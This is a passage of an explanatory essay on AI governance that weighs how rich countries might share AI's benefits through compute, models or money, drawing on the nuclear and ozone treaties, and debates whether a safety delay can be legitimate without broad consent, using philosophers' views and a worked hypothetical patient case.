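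The model leaves out countries with no chance of winning, but an example can include one. Suppose such a country would gain 0.3 if AI went well and lose 1 in a catastrophe (both figures are invented). A race is then worth 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 1, or about 0.1, to the country. A pause followed by a safe launch is worth 0.3, so the country should support the pause. But if the terms of the pause permanently reduced its benefits to below about 0.1, it should prefer the race.

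Both sides can therefore be right, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the limits would take away. If the country would lose 3 rather than 1 in a catastrophe, the race is worth about −0.2 to it, and it should accept even a pause that left it with nothing. The example ignores the harm from waiting, which by Bostrom's reasoning is greater where people have fewer years left to live.

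### Computing power, models or money

Poorer countries also have a claim to some of the benefits of AI because everyone in the world bears some of the risk from its development, an argument that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions. The paper notes that many international agreements are closer to deals, in which each side gives something to get something it wants. Malawi's moral claim is at least as strong as India's, but India has far more to offer in a deal because it has more engineers, a larger market and a better chance of building advanced AI itself.

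*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that the leading states and companies could share. Of these, computing power would give the recipient the most control. Governments could jointly fund a shared data center, as European countries do with the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidize computing time for developers in poor countries. Kenyan researchers could then build models for local languages or crop diseases, which foreign companies may have little reason to do.

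Sharing computing power poses a security risk because someone could use it to train a dangerous model. More developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Renting out computing time is safer than shipping chips because the provider can check what kind of work a customer is doing and cut off access, but that control gives the recipient a reason to prefer chips. Computing power is also of limited use without skilled people, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

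Access to finished models would help people sooner, since they would not have to build anything. Companies could charge less in poor countries, or governments could subsidize the price. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. The objection is that people could misuse the models, for instance in cyberattacks or to design biological weapons. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't take the model back. Access through the company's servers is therefore safer, but it leaves recipients more dependent on the company.

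Money is the most flexible option, because a government can spend it on clinics or schools as easily as on AI. Companies could pay through something like the Windfall Clause, or rich countries could tax AI profits and give more aid. The security objection is weakest for money, although a government could use it to buy chips. Dennis and colleagues think it is harder to decide who should receive the money. Paying citizens directly bypasses their government, while paying the government risks political interference.

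Any of the three could come with conditions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests giving countries access to safe AI technology if they join an agreement on stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the misuse of AI in a poorer country could also threaten rich countries, which might therefore want such a deal.

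Dennis and colleagues warn that conditions can become coercive, for example if a country has to use one company's cloud services or give up building rival models. A supplier could also break its promise after the recipient had come to rely on it, leaving the recipient worse off than if it had never accepted. Sharing technology with a rival power that is far behind may bring it close enough to the lead that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money is less likely to have this effect, and it makes losing the race less harmful.

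People in poorer countries can already use chatbots without any international agreement, and the cost of using AI models has been falling quickly. An offer of access in exchange for limits therefore has to include something these countries would not soon get anyway, such as the newest models, which are also the most dangerous to share.

### What the nuclear treaty bought

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known case of countries accepting limits in exchange for technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and provided for help with it. The five nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate in good faith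 toward disarmament.

Poorer members received less than many had hoped. The IAEA budgets roughly €100 million a year for technical cooperation, and has helped them with cancer treatment, pest control and crop breeding. But few developing countries have nuclear power, and in Africa only South Africa has a working nuclear power station. The five nuclear powers also kept their weapons, although the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

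Compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been much better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programs while members, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

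The promised technology probably wasn't what persuaded most countries to comply. West Germany and Japan had American military protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. The IAEA's help was not a strong incentive to join the treaty either, because the agency's members could receive it without joining.

Dennis and colleagues suggest an AI agreement modeled on Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. Under such an agreement, one country's misuse of shared AI could end the sharing for everyone. In the nuclear case, Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States provided the heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. The main suppliers responded by tightening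 their export rules, including for countries that had kept their promises.

India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the division between nuclear powers and everyone else discriminatory. An AI agreement that let current developers keep their most capable models but barred others from building any would invite the same objection. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can weigh uranium but can't easily track copies of a model's files. American promises of military protection helped persuade some countries to forgo nuclear weapons, but would not make up for lost economic growth.

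### How the ozone fund worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out because replacing the chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay developing countries' additional costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

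The fund paid developing countries for particular tasks, not for agreeing to the treaty. These tasks included converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant, training technicians and staffing a government ozone office. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of both groups. The protocol acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive, which gave them a strong argument if the donors stopped paying.

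The donors largely kept their promise. They have contributed about $5 billion, less than $1 for each person now living in a developing country. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The worst known breach came after 2012, when emissions of a banned CFC rose again. Scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

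The fund was one of several reasons for this success. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out was costly. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, and people with new refrigerators hardly noticed the difference. A long pause in AI would be harder to accept because it could delay medical treatments that have no substitute. Governments would also find it harder to detect violations because a secret training run, unlike emissions of the controlled chemicals, leaves no trace in the atmosphere, although large data centers are difficult to hide.

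A similar fund could still work for measures with a definite cost. It could pay a country to set up a testing agency, inspect data centers or keep track of advanced chips. If 100 countries each needed $20 million a year for this (an invented figure), the total would be $2 billion a year. That would be affordable but would cover only enforcement. Patients and businesses that had to wait for better AI would receive nothing, so their governments might also want model access or more money.

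### Would voters in rich countries pay?

Payments to poorer countries have more public support than the scarcity of such proposals suggests. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a global carbon price that would fund equal cash payments to people around the world. Most people in these countries would lose money, because they cause more emissions than the world average. About three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the scheme, knowing what it would cost them.

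Fabre and colleagues tested whether people's stated support was sincere and concluded that it was. People also preferred political programs with the scheme to those without it. Other transfers had widespread support too, including more foreign aid and a wealth tax to fund low-income countries.

Support for the global scheme was far higher than for the French carbon tax with equal payments, which only 10% of respondents approved of during the Yellow Vest protests. This may be partly because of the timing, and partly because a global scheme addresses the complaint that one country's sacrifice achieves little while others keep polluting. But polls have overestimated support for carbon taxes before.

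Governments give less than these majorities would suggest. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, in 2023. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. A poorer country negotiating over AI would know this record, and might ask for the money or the computing power before it accepted any limits.

Pollsters do not seem to have asked people in rich countries whether they would share AI's gains with poorer ones. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 51% of Americans said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% said it would narrow it. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats). Those respondents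 might accept a payment to poorer countries more readily than a transfer of chips or advanced models, which could look like giving up the US lead.

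## Can a safety measure be legitimate without broad consent?

A citizen can't opt out of a law that slows AI down, as a country can with a treaty. Someone who loses from the law might therefore claim that the government must get their agreement or compensate them before it acts. This requirement is appealing because it would stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

The main difficulty with requiring everyone's consent is that it gives each person a veto. Almost any law makes someone worse off, and that person could refuse both the law and any compensation offered. Some losses can't be compensated at all, such as a patient's death during a delay. A veto also protects the status quo, which people may not have consented to either. If one investor could block a safety measure, everyone else would have to live with a risk they never accepted.

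An invented case helps to compare philosophers' answers. Suppose a country of 300 million people makes developers hold back their next models for six months. The delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone there from 5% to 4.9%. It also postpones a new treatment for a fatal disease, so 50,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. On average, the lower risk saves 300,000 lives, six times the number lost to the delay. But one of the 50,000 is Maria, who is already ill and doesn't agree to wait.

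### Did anyone agree to be governed?

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that a state has the right to rule a person only if that person has actually consented. He distinguishes this right from justification, which requires that a type of state be morally acceptable and that people have good reason to prefer it to having no state. Even a justified state has no right to command someone who never agreed to its rule, much as a well-run club can't charge fees to people who haven't joined. Simmons concludes that no existing state is legitimate toward even a majority of its subjects.

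Even a poll in which 90% favored the delay wouldn't show that the government had the right to impose it. Simmons points out that a government could win people's loyalty by indoctrination, and that oppressed people have often come to believe in their rulers' right to rule.

However, Simmons also thinks that some acts are justified whoever does them. Even the Nazi government was justified in punishing rapists, and anyone may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to sink an overloaded lifeboat. A government with no right to rule could therefore be justified in stopping a company from endangering everyone. Maria's case is harder because, although she dies so that others are safer, as the swimmer does, she endangers nobody, and the delay removes only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

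Ryan Doody considers a similar problem in pandemic lockdowns. If people have a right not to face a significant risk of grievous harm from others, the state may use force to protect that right, and the people it restrains have no right to do what it forbids. This argument would answer the developers' objection if their models were dangerous enough. It might also answer Maria's, if she has no right to a cure that a company can produce only by endangering others. But that reply is weak when the extra danger is small.

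Since David Hume in the 18th century, critics of consent theories have objected that most governments began in violence and that universal consent isn't feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes David Estlund's alternative, in which a refusal to consent can be invalid under certain conditions. An investor's refusal might be invalid if the investor would lose only a little money, but it is much harder to say the same of Maria's.

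### Reasons that others could accept

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, asks whether citizens could reasonably accept the reasons for a law, not whether they have agreed to it. People who propose terms of cooperation must believe that others could reasonably agree to them as free and equal citizens, without being manipulated or pressured by a weak social position. When citizens and officials follow this rule on a fundamental question, a law with majority support binds everyone, including those who think it a mistake. Reasonable citizens will keep to fair terms "even at the cost of their own interests" if others do the same.

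This view doesn't give Maria a veto. The delay protects everyone's life, including hers, and she can recognize that as a good reason even though she loses. Rawls himself thought it sensible to limit expensive care that prolongs a dying person's life by only days or weeks. But Maria might have lived for decades, and she could fairly ask why she has to lose so much for such a small reduction in risk. If the government could have exempted medical uses of the new models and didn't try, it would have no answer that she could reasonably accept.

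Some of Rawls's successors require a decision to rest on reasons that all reasonable people could share, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others require only that all reasonable people could support the decision, each for reasons of their own. A worker might back the delay to keep a job, and a parent might back it to protect a child. The second requirement makes coalitions easier to form, but it also brings back something like the veto, because Maria can be reasonable and still have no reason of her own to support the delay.

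Simmons objects that Rawls defines "reasonable" too narrowly. For Rawls, reasonable people are already willing to cooperate on fair political terms. Someone who would rather be left alone, or who thinks that states are inherently violent, therefore counts as unreasonable and is owed no justification. People who have given up on political institutions could be excluded in the same way. Rawls does offer them some protection, since terms that poor people tolerate only because they are powerless fail his test. He also wanted public deliberation "set free from the curse of money", which is a problem for both sides of the AI debate because they spent money on the 2026 midterms.

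### What could Maria reasonably reject?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism allows an act only under a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that objections have to be personal, so people can't add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. A contractualist would save one person's life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. Comparing 300,000 lives with 50,000 therefore doesn't settle Maria's case. *So severe and close restraint* summarizes the critics' argument that such sums let a government sacrifice some people for the greater benefit of others.

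Risk makes contractualism harder to apply, because people's prospects before an event can differ greatly from their outcomes after it. Johann Frick judges by prospects. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but paralyze one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die if doctors chose the risky vaccine, so someone who judges by outcomes would reject it. Frick would choose it because it gives every child better prospects. Rüger calculates that if life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99. Scanlon first judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

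Under Frick's method, the six-month delay is acceptable if nobody can yet tell who will need the treatment. Each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe falls by 1 in 1,000, while their chance of dying untreated rises by only 1 in 6,000. But Maria already has the disease, and her almost certain death gives her a far stronger complaint than anyone else's 1-in-1,000 risk, so under the same method the delay is wrong.

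The answer could change if the hospitals lost their records, and Rüger thinks that makes no moral sense. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring the people inside but not killing them. If everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, shooting at the ordinary box gives every hostage slightly better prospects (about 9.6 against 9.5 on the same scale). By Frick's method, we should then let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger denies that hiding the victim's identity could make this right.

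Judging by outcomes is also hard to apply to AI. In the vaccine example, each child faces a separate risk, so some deaths are practically certain. An AI catastrophe, as imagined here, kills everyone or nobody. Skipping the delay has a 99.9% chance of harming nobody and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. With the delay, patients certainly die. If contractualists discount the complaint about catastrophe because it is so unlikely to arise, Maria's complaint wins. If they count it in full, there are deaths on both sides, and the strength of individual complaints can't decide between them.

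Several philosophers have tried to combine or repair these methods. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Tomi Francis argues that protecting many people from a small risk of serious harm sometimes matters more than saving a few who would certainly suffer the same harm, which could permit the delay. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* gives priority to people who definitely exist over people who may not. Maria definitely exists, but so does everyone else now at risk, so the principle would help her mainly against the claims of future generations.

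Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that any such repair will work. She argues that principles that forbid adding up harms "would rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Maria's case illustrates the problem, because both imposing the delay and not imposing it expose somebody to a risk of death.

### What does a majority owe the losers?

Citizens who can't agree on the reasons for a delay might still agree on a fair way to decide. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that democratic authority rests on treating people as equals in ways they can recognize. An equal vote is the clearest example. The paper also describes Hélène Landemore's argument that diverse groups deliberating together make better decisions than individual experts. Patients, for example, know more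 than AI researchers about what a six-month wait would do to them, even if the researchers know most about the risk of catastrophe.

Maria will not be alive for the next election, and patients abroad never had a vote, so the common defense of majority rule, that the losers can organize and win next time, does not apply to them. The majority therefore has to protect them in the law. It could exempt specialized medical systems, let doctors use a delayed model under supervision for dying patients, and end the delay automatically unless the legislature votes to renew it. Some patients might still die, but the government could show them that it had looked for ways to avoid this. Of all these standards, a fair vote with protections for the losers is probably the one a real government has the best chance of meeting.

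### Nobody agreed to superintelligence either

Developers also impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new AI model might endanger.

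Häggström accepts that a universal veto is unworkable. As the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, anything less than a veto doesn't deserve to be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström still thinks AI companies need democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. The 2026 midterms fell short of that, since the AI measures on local ballots concerned data centers rather than AI risk.

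Agreeing to one risk is also different from agreeing to a series of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2% per model, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases.

Creating a danger, as a developer does, usually needs a stronger justification than withholding a benefit, as a government does when it imposes a delay. But the government would be using force to stop a willing company from supplying a treatment to a patient who wants it, so it can't claim to be doing nothing. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people who want to build artificial general intelligence should have to demonstrate that the risks are manageable. That is reasonable when a mistake could kill everyone,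 but the government still has to show that its particular delay would make people safer.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposed a ban that would end only with both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō, a campaign group.

The Statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean anything from a poll majority in one country to the agreement of most of the world. It also requires public buy-in for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. The Statement's supporters could reply that nobody needs permission to refuse a dangerous gamble. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That distinction might not matter to someone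 waiting for a cure, since either policy could delay it.

The institute did have some evidence of public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) cites the institute's poll of Americans, in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because a person can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing the race.

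A long ban would need much broader agreement than a six-month delay because many more people would be in Maria's position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that might last for decades. It concedes that the world would forgo beneficial AI and that the treaty could give authoritarian governments new opportunities, but it considers the present course riskier.

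### Safety for whom?

Some critics think that policies against catastrophic risk neglect people whom AI already harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to multiplying a small chance of extinction by endless future generations, because no present injustice can outweigh the result. It argues that because nearly everyone opposes extinction, policies to prevent it look neutral, which lets politicians avoid trade-offs that voters should decide. It adds that a focus on superintelligence suits AI companies, which can present safety research as proof of responsibility while avoiding accountability for the harm their products do now.

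Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks whose safety the policies protect. SB 1047, a California bill, focused on disasters with mass casualties or huge financial losses, so a model could have satisfied it and still discriminated against job applicants. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a similar point at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 when she asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang also argues that talk of catastrophe or a cold war with China serves particular commercial and political interests and shuts down debate.

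This criticism affects legitimacy as well as priorities. Suppose a biased hiring system keeps rejecting someone, and the government asks that person to pay for protection against a catastrophe while doing nothing about the hiring system. The person could reasonably call the terms unfair, even if the catastrophe is a real danger.

TechTarget's *AI existential risk* reports fears that a pause would create a "protective moat" around firms such as OpenAI, a charge similar to David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture. A ban on building models as large as today's leading ones could do that, but a pause on only the most advanced models would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

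Supporters of safety measures can answer much of the criticism about future generations. The calculation in Maria's case counts only people alive now. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions, but he now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. If AI might kill everyone by 2030, people have enough reason to worry about themselves and their families. The charge that safety measures cost companies little is more accurate for research grants and voluntary promises than for a compulsory delay, which costs developers revenue.

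Some campaigners reply that both kinds of harm arise because a few companies can make risky decisions for everyone without answering to anyone. If so, independent audits and liability could help with both. But a six-month wait would do nothing about biased hiring, so a government that wanted broader agreement would have to add other protections to the law.

### Legitimacy before influence

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a related criticism of the AI safety movement, arguing that it tends to accumulate power whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to keep some research secret. Outsiders can't check its motives, so they judge it by how much power it gains, and many resist. Ngo therefore recommended more work on legitimacy, such as informing the public and designing safeguards against concentrated power. He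 also thought that decision-makers' broad competence mattered more than whether they were already worried about AI.

Building legitimacy takes time, and if catastrophe could come within a few years, persuading a handful of officials might do more good than educating millions of voters. Ngo answers this objection by arguing that struggles over AI will increasingly attract people who are much better at winning them, so a movement that relies on influence would lose.

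His argument is mainly about avoiding a backlash, and a movement can look legitimate without being legitimate. But informing the public would help with both the appearance and the reality. People can't consent to a delay, or to the risk it is meant to reduce, if they have never heard of it.

### Can a citizens' assembly supply consent?

A citizens' assembly brings together people selected at random to resemble the population, who study an issue and recommend policies. A deliberative poll usually involves more people, who answer the same questions before and after discussing them in small groups. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). Participants choose among options set by the organizers, so a poll that offered only a delay or no delay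 would miss the medical exemption that might satisfy Maria.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, help for people changing careers, labels for human-made work, laws on ethical AI, and limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own. They thought AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics to keep up, so they urged politicians to act sooner. The summary of their proposals doesn't include a pause.

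In a survey of 734 residents of the region before the assembly, 63% were concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 57% for universities. But the 20 proposals don't show what members would give up for safety, or whether they would delay a treatment to reduce a small risk of catastrophe.

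The organizers had invited 7,000 randomly selected people. About 10% answered the survey, and 177 people, or 2.5% of those invited, were willing to attend all four days. The table compares the groups.

| Group | University education | Placed themselves on the political right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents (734) | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteers (177) | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Assembly members (40) | 37.5% | 8.1% |

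University-educated people were more likely to volunteer, and people on the right were less likely to. The organizers corrected for this by giving volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection. They tried to balance the assembly by age, sex, education, region and politics, but not by income or past voting. Very few members were unemployed, most said their households had at least enough money, and many voted regularly. Poor and politically disengaged people, whose consent is most in doubt, were therefore largely missing.

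In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. According to the university's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*, the recommendation came from a meeting of stakeholders in March 2026, not from a random sample of the public.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, points out that supporting public deliberation in general doesn't settle which AI questions an assembly should answer. Specialists are better placed to estimate whether a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%, but they have no special authority to answer the moral question of whether that reduction is worth the lives of 50,000 patients.

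Organizers could recruit more people who are poor or politically disengaged by reserving places according to income and voting history, replacing lost wages and visiting people who ignore the letter. The EPFL AI Center suspects that short deadlines and the technical subject discouraged some people from replying. Better recruitment would make an assembly's advice more representative, but 40 members can't consent for the more than 6,000 people who never answered the invitation. A legislature would still have to vote on the delay and be accountable to all of them.
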